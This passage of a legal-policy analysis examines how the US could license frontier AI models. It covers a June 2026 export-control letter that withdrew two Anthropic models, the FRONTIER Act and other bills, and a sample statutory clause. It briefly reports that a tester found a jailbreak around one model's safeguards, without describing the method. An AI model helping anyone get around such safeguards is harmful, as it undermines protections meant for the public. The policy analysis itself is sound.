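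Lawsuits are also too slow to correct a short delay. If a company had sued the OCC on July 20, 2026, the agency would have finished its rule long before a typical appeal reached a hearing. The threat of a suit matters more when a delay lasts years, as when pediatricians sued over the postponed deadline for e-cigarette applications.

### What an AI statute would share

An AI licensing act could easily repeat the conditions that slowed the stablecoin rules. If Congress told the Commerce Department to set the training threshold, the Energy Department to design the tests and the Defense Department to handle classified results, each would need to know what the others had decided. Giving the whole rule to one department would avoid much of this coordination, but that department would still face long technical comments from a few companies with a lot to lose.

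In other ways, the stablecoin agencies had an easier task than an AI regulator would. The OCC has chartered banks since the 1860s and employs people who examine reserves and capital. States had regulated dollar-backed stablecoins for about a decade. Congress could also write a central requirement that an accountant can check, which is that an issuer must hold a dollar in reserve for each token. No similar measure exists for the safety of an AI model. A stablecoin licence also gives banks and other companies a clear legal route into a market that many want to enter, whereas an AI licence would mostly restrict what developers can now do without permission. For these reasons, the OCC's 15 months is closer to a good result for a first AI licensing rule than to a typical one.

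The fallback date would also work differently for AI. Suppose that from January 1, 2029, an act forbids companies to train models above 10^26 operations without a licence, whether or not the rules are ready. If the department had not published an application form by then, the requirement would amount to a ban, and developers would ask Congress or a court to suspend it. If the requirement began only when the rules were final, developers would lose nothing by a delay, so they would have little reason to press for a quick rule. A fixed date would give them a reason, but Congress would need to say what happens to training runs already under way and to applications the department has not decided.

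Approving applications by default is also riskier for AI. A stablecoin issuer that gets its licence because the FDIC missed the 120-day limit must still hold full reserves, and the FDIC can examine it afterwards. If an AI department missed the same limit, a developer could publish a model that nobody had finished testing and be unable to withdraw it.

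## The June 2026 export-control order on two AI models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, with a single letter. Anthropic withdrew both models worldwide within hours, and the department lifted the requirement 18 days later. The OCC needed 15 months to write its stablecoin rule, but the department could act without a rulemaking because the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts it from most of the APA. No court has decided whether the 2018 act covers the use of an AI model over the internet, and the arguments that it does are weak.

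### The executive order and the letter

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. The company let only the US government and a few dozen security vendors and technology companies test the model, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which sets out a voluntary framework and disclaims mandatory licensing. The order calls for benchmarks for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models".

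Anthropic released Fable 5, essentially Mythos with safeguards for public use, on June 9, according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S*. It had already given the government a preview. Within days, a tester found a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts of what followed. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak could produce a working cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models shared.

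At 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter, a private notice that one company now needs an export licence for a given item or transaction. Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The order still allowed Americans to use both models, but Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. HSF Kramer reports that the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

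| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the letter |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 | Commerce sends the letter, and Anthropic withdraws both models | 0 |
| June 16 | Bloomberg publishes the letter | 4 |
| June 23 | Legion, an Anthropic customer, sues the government | 11 |
| June 26 | Commerce lets certain partners use Mythos 5 | 14 |
| June 30 | Commerce lifts the licence requirement | 18 |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores worldwide access to Fable 5 | 19 |

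On June 26, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5, but did not change the requirement for Fable 5, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In the negotiations that ended the dispute, Anthropic agreed to search for its own security flaws, coordinate future launches with the government and report malicious use, according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Commerce's AI laboratory also tested Anthropic's new safety filter.

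### Why the department did not need a rulemaking

Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts functions under the export act from the APA's sections on rulemaking and judicial review. The department therefore did not have to publish a proposal, take comments, wait 30 days or show good cause for skipping those steps. A company also can't use the APA to argue that an export control is arbitrary and capricious.

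The letter also went through few checks inside the government. Jeffrey Kessler heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the Commerce Department. At a House committee hearing in July, reported by S&P Global (2026), he said that an "is informed" letter does not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review applications for export licences. He also said the government had assessed the risks itself, and he credited such work to Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

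BIS has sent such letters for years, mostly to stop American companies from selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. These letters often come before a public rule on the same subject, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains. The June letter was far broader because it covered every foreign national.

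A company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution, for example its protection of speech. It can also argue that the department acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers, but this claim rarely succeeds. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited it to cases in which an agency goes entirely beyond its powers and violates a specific prohibition in a statute.

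The D.C. Circuit had applied a similar test to the export act in *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022). The department had put a Chinese textile company on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour. The court held that the company could not sue under the APA and that its *ultra vires* claim would probably fail because the department had not clearly exceeded its authority.

Suppose a judge thinks it 60 percent likely that the export act does not cover remote use of an AI model. The department would lose an ordinary APA case, because Loper Bright requires the judge to adopt the best reading. It would probably win an *ultra vires* case, because its reading is not clearly wrong. Moloney (2025), in *BIS Meets Loper Bright*, considers the decision a particular concern for agencies that, like BIS, rely on broad phrases such as "national security". But Chief Justice Roberts based the decision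 on the APA's judicial review section, which does not apply to export controls. That exemption protects BIS from much of the risk, though a judge might still follow Loper Bright's general approach.

A company could also ignore a letter and fight the penalty, since the act keeps the APA's hearing procedures for civil penalties. Few companies would risk it, because civil penalties can be large and wilful violations are also crimes. Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026) records a penalty of about $252 million in February against Applied Materials, a maker of chip equipment, for exports to China without a licence. The penalty was twice the value of the shipments, the maximum the law allowed.

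### The two provisions Commerce cited

The first provision cited in the letter was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, part of the export act. It lets the department control emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It also expressly allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required for export", so the department can impose a license requirement by letter.

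But the U.S. Code limits that authority to technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and subsection (a) requires the identification process to include a notice and comment period. The exemption from the APA does not remove this requirement, because the requirement comes from the export act itself. Neither Mayer Brown nor Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* mentions any earlier step by the department to identify Fable 5, Mythos 5 or AI models in general as such a technology.

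The department could reply that it took comments in 2018 on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI. But it did so in an advance notice, where it asked which technologies it should identify and did not identify any. If the department has no better reply, this is the critics' strongest point, because they could show that it broke a specific requirement, not just that it chose a doubtful reading. The department was also using the ordinary route for other controls under the same section. Eight days before the letter, it sent OIRA an interim final rule on "critical technologies", according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Critical Technologies Controls IFR to OMB* (2026).

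The letter's other basis was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, the rules that BIS enforces. It lets BIS require a licence for specific exports when there is an unacceptable risk that a military-intelligence agency in certain countries, including China and Russia, will end up with the item. Mayer Brown accepts that there was public evidence of such a risk, given the models' reported capabilities. But the letter also applied to people outside those agencies, such as a Canadian software engineer.

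The department's best answer is that a foreign spy can open an account through a Canadian company and Anthropic would have no way of knowing, so a ban on every foreign user might be the only one that works. But the same reasoning would justify a worldwide ban on almost any online service useful to spies, even though the regulation names particular countries and refers to specific exports.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

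Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers. Under export law, a "release" of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). If an Anthropic employee from France can copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), that is probably a release. The Harvard Law Review essay and Rozenshtein treat weights as technology that export law can cover.

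The model runs on a server that Anthropic controls, and ordinary users receive its answers but never its weights. A ban on exporting weights would therefore not have stopped the public from using Fable 5. Rozenshtein adds that such a ban could have shut out some of the foreign researchers whom Anthropic needed to fix the jailbreak.

Commerce could cite distillation as one reason a model's answers matter. In distillation, a competitor sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies such as DeepSeek have copied capabilities this way. If a foreign laboratory can acquire much of a model's capability by asking it questions, the department could argue that access amounts to a release.

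Critics reply that BIS has already rejected this kind of reasoning for other software. In a 2016 rule, the agency said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. Its regulations also exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay compares distillation to this process. The comparison is fair, but distillation may be easier, and the department could argue that this difference matters when the capability is dangerous enough.

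The other argument, which Rozenshtein proposed, is stronger. Under the regulations, "technology" includes information necessary for developing or using controlled items, and some tools for cyberattacks are controlled items. If a user in Moscow gets Fable 5 to write instructions for breaking into a power company's network, Anthropic has sent that information abroad, wherever the model's weights are stored.

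This argument supports a narrower order than the one Commerce issued. A request for attack instructions might produce controlled technology, but the letter also banned requests that would not, such as one for a soup recipe. It named the two models but no category of answer, and it did not specify which controlled items the answers would help someone build. The department would have to argue that a total ban was a sensible precaution because Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest. That depends on how serious the jailbreak was. The two sides dispute this, and judges would be reluctant to rule against the department on it.

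A further problem is that BIS's advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of software as outside export control when the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown reports that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The House had passed a bill in January to give BIS power over remote access, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mayer Brown infers from the bill that Congress thought BIS lacked that power. The opinions are better evidence against BIS's authority than the bill is, because only one chamber had passed the bill and some members may have supported it only to remove doubt.

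In an ordinary APA case, the department would probably lose on the ban's application to everyday users. It would have a much better chance under the *ultra vires* test, at least on this question, because no provision clearly says that remote use is not an export. The major questions doctrine might help a challenger, but the tariff ruling did not settle how strongly it applies in foreign affairs.

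### The lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, a start-up that makes litigation software, sued in the federal district court in Washington on June 23. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported the filing the next day. Legion had built its product on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada who lost access. It asked the court to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026).

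The complaint in *Legion Legaltech v. United States* argued that Commerce had exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that using a model over the internet is not a release. It also argued that Fable's answers are "informational materials", which IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind the 2025 tariffs, exempts from the President's controls. That argument would be more useful against an order under IEEPA, but Commerce based this one on a different statute.

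Commerce lifted the licence requirement a week after Legion sued, and Legion then dropped the case before a judge had ruled on any of its arguments. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was really about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI services without warning, evidence or process, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. That question remains open, so the next company to receive a letter will have no precedent to rely on.

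Anthropic did not sue. HSF Kramer concludes that negotiation may get a company a faster and better result than a lawsuit, which is reasonable advice given that a typical D.C. Circuit appeal takes 17 months. But if every company settles, courts will never decide how far the department's power extends. A court can act within days on a request for emergency relief, as the Fifth Circuit did with the vaccination rule, so a company could challenge an order that lasts 18 days, though the court probably could not reach a final decision in that time.

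### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce had used its exemption from the APA for a much larger AI rule the year before. On January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office, its Bureau of Industry and Security published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, an interim final rule usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It created a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, with different limits for different groups of countries. It also required a licence to export the unpublished weights of certain models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

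Companies had until May 15 to comply with much of the rule. On May 13, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it, as Thompson Hine's *Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports. The new administration ended the rule after 118 days just by announcing that it disagreed, without any court having ruled against it.

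The formal repeal took another 18 months. Commerce removed most of the rule, including the control on model weights, in another interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Until then, companies could not be sure which parts of the old text still described the government's policy. When Commerce sent the June letter, the control on weights was still in the regulations, but officials were not enforcing it. Even if enforced, it would have covered only the weights, not the public's use of Fable 5.

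The exemption made the AI Diffusion Rule easy to issue and repeal. The Environmental Protection Agency had to defend its repeal of the Clean Power Plan in court, and lost. But opponents of the AI Diffusion Rule's repeal could not have used the APA to argue that Commerce lacked good reasons for it. A new administration can change export controls as quickly as the previous one imposed them, so a company planning a training run several years ahead cannot rely on them to last.

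The November rule shows another way to regulate remote access. It requires a licence to export advanced chips when the exporter knows that a data centre will use them to provide a large amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. Because the licence applies to the chips, which are plainly exportable goods, Commerce did not need to claim that using a chip over the internet is itself an export. That approach would not have worked for Fable 5, which ran on Anthropic's own servers.

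### Licensing without a licensing statute

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the administration now licenses frontier AI models in practice, without a statute providing for it. The think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, cites OpenAI's release of GPT-5.6. On June 26, while the licence requirement for Fable 5 was still in force, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had approved a broad launch.

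OpenAI might have agreed anyway, so its decision does not prove that it felt threatened. Kessler's testimony is better evidence. A congressman asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily, and he replied that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they do not follow the executive order's process.

The June letter is legally compatible with the order's disclaimer, though the Center for American Progress calls it a stark contradiction. The disclaimer covers only what its section of the order authorizes, and Commerce relied on the export act. But a developer deciding whether to join a voluntary review will care more about the letter than the disclaimer.

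Developers outside the process cannot easily find out what it requires. The administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner, who also wrote the think tank's article, asks which models the framework covers, who may see it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with other governments. The think tank warns that without published standards, officials could favour one company over its competitors, or give one party's campaign committee early access to a new model before an election.

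Members of both parties have raised related concerns. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, objected to the government making major policy through private letters instead of rules that apply to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler answered that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

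The case for a fast tool is also strong. Fable 5 had been public for three days when Commerce acted. Even the chemical security rule, which Congress ordered in unusually clear terms, took six months. If the government's view of the jailbreak was right, waiting for a rulemaking would have given attackers that much time with the model. Just Security argues that unless the government will consider broader AI safety rules, one-off private orders may be the only tool Commerce has.

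Many critics of the order accept that the government needs to act quickly. The Center for American Progress says the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict a model, with disclosure and court review. Days before the letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the government should be able to block a model that outside assessors find unacceptably dangerous, with safeguards against favouritism. Bills in Congress would create such powers. The remaining dispute is over how much evidence officials should need and how soon a judge should be able to review it.

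Even people who want the government to be able to act quickly should want a better tool than the export act. The act cannot stop a company from training a dangerous model in the United States, and the regulations exempt software that is already widely available, which could include a model whose weights anyone can download. The June order affected Americans only because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign. HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect users' nationality. If Anthropic can identify its foreign users when it receives another such order, it could comply by cutting off only them, and an American criminal could keep using the jailbroken model.

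## The AI bills of 2026 and what a licensing statute has to say

Congress could pass a law that expressly grants the power to license AI models, which would settle the question the June 2026 order left open. The MONITOR Act would reportedly grant that power. Most other 2026 proposals rely on audits, safety plans and emergency orders blocking a model, so they would not give the Commerce Department authority to write a licensing rule.

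### Whether an agency can license AI now

According to *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), no federal agency has general authority to restrict the development or release of frontier models. The Federal Aviation Administration can regulate AI in aircraft and the Food and Drug Administration can regulate it in medical devices, but neither can regulate the underlying model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can publish standards but cannot enforce them.

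The best candidate among older statutes may be the Defense Production Act of 1950, which President Biden used in a 2023 executive order on AI. It lets the President put defence orders ahead of private contracts, forbid the hoarding of scarce materials and demand information from companies. Mark and Scher think that, on a generous reading, the President could use it to make cloud companies serve government-vetted customers first or report large training runs. Neither power would stop a company from releasing a model. The act exists to secure supplies, and a model's weights are hardly scarce, because anyone who has them can copy them. Nobody challenged the 2023 order in court before President Trump revoked it, so its legal basis was never tested.

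Nine months after the paper appeared, Commerce restricted foreign access to two models under export law. The order does not refute the paper, because it left domestic access alone and rested on weak legal grounds, but it shows that an agency can restrict a model without clear authority if the company complies and no court rules on the order. The paper's claim predicts what courts would uphold more reliably than what officials would try.

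### What the bills would do

The most detailed proposal is the FRONTIER Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, with two other Republicans and three Democrats, including Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations and requires more of larger companies. Every developer must publish a report on its model's abilities and risks by the time it releases the model. A developer that has spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years must also publish a safety plan, follow it, and hire an auditor every year. A developer with more than $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue must also hire an "independent verification organization" to judge whether its safeguards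 are good enough.

That organization needs a licence from the Commerce Department, but the model doesn't, so a company could release a model without waiting for anyone's approval. If the organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). The bill would also override state laws on the same subjects. Its wording appears to cover any state rule that, because of catastrophic risk, requires developers to get approval before training or releasing a model. If so, the bill would block state licensing of models on those grounds without creating a federal licence for them.

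A new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to write three sets of rules, all through notice and comment. Two OIRA reviews at the 2025 average length would take 156 of those days, leaving 24 to draft the rules, take comments and answer them. Large developers would have to publish their safety plans a year after the act passed, whether or not the rules were ready. If the rules took 460 days, as the OCC's stablecoin rule did, the duty to publish would begin 95 days before companies knew what a plan must contain.

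The table compares the bill with two drafts that also deal with blocking a model.

| | FRONTIER Act | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence to train or release a model | No | None reported | No |
| Licence for outside evaluators | Yes | Who runs the tests is in dispute | No |
| Who can block a model | Commerce Secretary | The government, with details unsettled | A court, at the government's request |
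| Grounds for blocking | Imminent catastrophic risk | Model judged unsafe | Imminent catastrophic risk |
| Role of the courts | Review of final orders in the D.C. district court | Developer can challenge the decision in federal court | Government must persuade a court first |
| State AI laws | Overrides those on the same subjects | Overrides them | Overrides some |

The Senate talks involve John Thune, the majority leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Their draft would also give developers a duty of care, meaning they must design their products to prevent catastrophes. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a Reuters report based on interviews with aides and others close to the talks. The senators had not published a text by mid-September.

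Politico published Anthropic's draft on October 16. It would limit government action to imminent catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026). The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the company promised to rewrite the clause on state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Commerce can indeed send a letter today without asking a judge. But that power may not be lawful, and the draft might replace it with a slower one that would survive a court challenge.

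Other proposals come closer to licensing. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, sponsored by the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley, would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the programme as approval before a model goes on the market. The department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system to Congress, which would then presumably have to pass a second law. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy outline from November, would have several agencies sort models into hazard levels within six months, as the government already does for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies. This arrangement could become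 a licensing system if a company needed an examiner's consent before releasing a model.

### The emergency power in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model. Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on a developer on March 1. The developer has until March 11 to ask for a hearing, and the department must then decide within 30 days, by April 10 at the latest. The provisional order lapses on April 15 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final order, which requires written findings and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew a final order only by making new findings.

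Except on a constitutional claim, courts may not review the provisional order until a final order is issued. The June 2026 order lasted 18 days, so a similar order under this bill would probably end before a court could review whether the facts supported it. After a final order, the case goes to the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule within ten days, and then to the D.C. Circuit.

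The bill would also make this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could no longer use an export-control letter for that purpose, but it might still send one on another ground, such as espionage. A developer challenging the letter would have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason for it.

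The definition of "imminent catastrophic risk" is likely to cause trouble. It means "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Read literally, the definition covers a risk that exists today even if the disaster is years away. The Secretary could then suspend almost any model that might one day help someone build a weapon. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" pointless. Under Loper Bright, the court would choose between these readings itself, so Congress would do better to state how soon the harm must be likely to occur.

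### The change of control in January 2027

*11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. LegiScan's record for the FRONTIER Act showed no action after the bill was referred to two committees. Cruz cancelled a committee session on AI legislation before the August recess and said in September that he might still hold one.

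When this Congress ends in early January 2027, bills that have not passed will expire, and their sponsors must reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers. They won 256 House seats and 55 Senate seats, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). The law firm expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda.

Those majorities are too small to pass a licensing act alone. Ending debate on most bills in the Senate takes 60 votes, so Democrats would need five Republicans. If President Trump vetoed the bill, they would need about 34 votes in the House and 12 in the Senate beyond their own to override him. His June executive order disclaimed mandatory licensing. A bill with sponsors from both parties therefore has the best chance. On November 19, after the election, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of one such bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office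 of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

Control of committees matters even if no bill passes. WilmerHale predicts that Democrats will use hearings and subpoenas to examine the Commerce Department's export decisions and its testing of AI models. Officials at those hearings may have to say whether they already have the power to license models, and a denial could later count against them in court, as the FDA's denial of authority over tobacco did.

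### Defining and updating "frontier model"

A statute can define the covered models itself or leave the definition to an agency. The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains that an agency can update a definition more easily than Congress can and usually knows the technology better, but that companies can challenge an agency's definition on grounds they cannot use against a statute. Congress can combine the advantages of both approaches by enacting a basic definition and letting the agency refine it.

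Most definitions so far use the amount of computing that went into training. A company can estimate that amount before training starts, and officials can check it. But computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, which is a rough guide to how dangerous it is. A fixed threshold also goes out of date as developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing. An early version of SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, dealt with this by also covering any model likely to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The final version dropped that test and exempted models that cost less than $100 million to train.

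The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness, and its updating clause doesn't fix it, because the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If a company matched today's best models using 10^25 operations, the act would not cover its model, however dangerous, and the department could not change that by regulation. Yet the same clause requires the department to set the threshold so that it captures the models that present catastrophic risk, taking account of advances in algorithms. If those advances require a lower threshold, the department cannot meet both requirements.

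The July text also has a drafting error. Its updating clause refers to the definitions by letter, but they are numbered. A court would probably overlook this, since the clause cites subsection (l), the twelfth letter, and "frontier model" is the twelfth definition. It is still the kind of mistake a company's lawyers would raise, and Congress can easily correct it before passage.

SB 1047 required a state agency to set new thresholds by January 2027 but kept the original ones in force if the agency was late. A similar clause is worth including in a federal statute because developers would still know which models the law covered if the agency missed its deadline.

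### A sample clause

The following text is an attempt to apply the lessons of the court cases. It is much shorter than a real bill, which would also need to define catastrophic harm, set penalties, and deal with training runs already under way.

> (a) No person may train or release a covered model without a license from the Secretary. The Secretary may refuse a license, or attach conditions appropriate to prevent catastrophic harm.
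>
> (b) "Covered model" means a general-purpose AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Secretary may by regulation raise or lower that number, or add a test of what a model can do, to cover the models that present a material risk of catastrophic harm.
>
> (c) In making these decisions, the Secretary shall weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm, the benefits of the models, and the burden on developers.
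>
> (d) The Secretary shall decide a complete application within 60 days, shall give reasons for any refusal, and shall bear the burden of justifying it in court.
>
> (e) The Secretary shall issue an interim final rule to carry out this section within 180 days. Sections 553(b) and (c) of title 5 shall not apply to that rule, but the Secretary shall first publish a draft and accept comments on it for 30 days.
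>
> (f) A challenge to a rule under this section may be brought only in the D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of the rule's publication.
>
> (g) If a court holds any part of this section invalid, the rest remains in force.

The opening words, "No person may", put the licence requirement in the statute itself, as Congress did for e-cigarettes. The words "train or release" cover both activities because the assisted-suicide case suggests that a court might not let a department use a power over one to regulate the other.

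The phrase "may refuse a license" addresses the argument that succeeded in Alabama in 1857, that a power to license does not include a power to prohibit. The word "appropriate" lets the department choose the conditions, and "to prevent catastrophic harm" limits that choice.

Because (b) sets a number, companies know from the first day whether they need a licence, whereas chemical plants had to wait months for the final list of chemicals. The wording "raise or lower" avoids the FRONTIER Act's problem. The power to add a test of abilities is the part most likely to be challenged in court, because companies could dispute whether a test measures danger.

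The department must consider every factor in (c), and challengers can argue in court that it ignored one, so the list should be short. It includes a model's benefits so that the department could license a model that carries some risk. The FDA could not do this with cigarettes under its old statute. The FRONTIER Act uses a similar test, which is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

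The 60-day limit in (d) keeps the department from blocking a model by doing nothing. If the department misses the limit, the developer can sue for a decision but doesn't get a licence by default. The clause puts the burden of proof on the government mainly for free-speech reasons.

The words "shall not apply" in (e) expressly exempt the first rule, and only that rule, from the APA's procedures. If the exemption covered every rule under the act, a new administration could repeal the licensing system without taking comments, much as Commerce abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule.

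Paragraph (f) would save the time a district court takes and stop companies from choosing a friendlier court, as NicQuid did. The FRONTIER Act names a court for challenges to emergency orders, but its rulemaking section names none for challenges to the rules, which would ordinarily start in a district court.

The last sentence, a severability clause, would help preserve the rest of the statute if a court struck down part of it. If a court held that requiring a licence to publish a model's weights violated the First Amendment, the licence requirement for training could survive. None of the FRONTIER Act's nine sections is a severability clause.

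The FRONTIER Act also lacks a section of findings, in which Congress explains why it is acting. Hawley's bill opens with a statement that advanced AI brings significant risks to national security and public safety. Such a statement can help against a major questions challenge by showing that Congress knew how much was at stake. But it cannot replace the words "without a license", because a court looks for an authorization, which a finding doesn't provide. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors could therefore more easily do without findings than without those words.

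### Exempting the rules from the usual procedure

The sample clause keeps OIRA review and some public comment. Mark and Scher would go further and have Congress exempt AI licensing from OIRA review, notice and comment, and the Paperwork Reduction Act. They argue that AI develops faster than agencies can complete these procedures, so a rule could be obsolete before it takes effect. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI development.

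They estimate that clearing an application form under the paperwork law would take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268. Clearance normally runs alongside the rulemaking, so the paperwork law would matter more later, when the department might need clearance for a new form each time it changed its safety tests.

They also suggest that Congress can implicitly exempt a rule from OIRA review by setting a deadline too short for the review. This is doubtful, because Executive Order 12866 requires an agency with a tight legal deadline to notify OIRA early and leave it as much time as practicable. If Congress wants an exemption, it should state one explicitly.

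An exemption that let the OCC skip everything after the proposal would have saved almost eight of the 15 months its stablecoin rule took, but the OCC would still have used some of that time to improve the text.

Skipping notice and comment would save time, but the department would lose its best chance to find mistakes before they bind anyone. Only a few companies have trained models of this size, and officials may not know that a proposed way of counting operations is impractical until an engineer tells them. An exemption would prevent lawsuits over the lack of notice and comment, but a rule issued without comments tends to have a thinner record, which makes it easier to attack as arbitrary.

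Comments also show the public who asked for what. The companies with the most at stake can get meetings with officials even without a comment period, but smaller competitors and outside researchers often can't. Without a public record of comments, it would be harder to tell whether officials had set a threshold just above one company's next model.

The case for exempting the rule from OIRA review is weaker still. The President can fire the Commerce Secretary, so the White House would review an important AI rule even if the statute exempted it. An exemption would mainly remove formal steps, such as logging meetings with outside parties. Congress could instead limit the review to 30 days for each draft, which would save about three months compared with the 2025 average and keep the records.

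### Delegation and control by the President

A licensing rule can be challenged under the nondelegation doctrine even if the statute behind it is clearly worded. For example, an act providing that "the Secretary may prohibit any computing activity for any reason" would be clear, but it might unlawfully transfer Congress's own power to make laws.

The Supreme Court rejected such a challenge 6–3 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The statute in that case requires telephone companies to pay into a fund that subsidizes service for rural and poor customers, and it sets no maximum for the payments. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. She concluded that a requirement to raise "sufficient" money did both, because it ruled out collecting too much as well as too little.

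An AI act like the sample clause would very likely pass that test, because its purpose is to prevent catastrophic harm and the Secretary may cover only models that present a material risk of it. Justices Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented and would require more from Congress, but they would need two more votes. A drafter can easily reduce the risk by defining catastrophic harm with numbers, as the FRONTIER Act does.

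Congress can no longer depend on a law that stops the President from firing commissioners over a disagreement, though some people would prefer an AI commission with that protection. *Trump v. Slaughter* concerned whether Congress can give it to members of the Federal Trade Commission. In September 2025, while the case was pending, the Supreme Court let the President keep the dismissed commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, out of her job. Anyone designing an AI commission should therefore assume that a President may be able to replace its members. If Congress included the protection anyway, it would need the severability clause so that a court could strike out the protection and leave the licensing power, as the Supreme Court did in 2020 when it removed the protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau but left the agency's powers in place.

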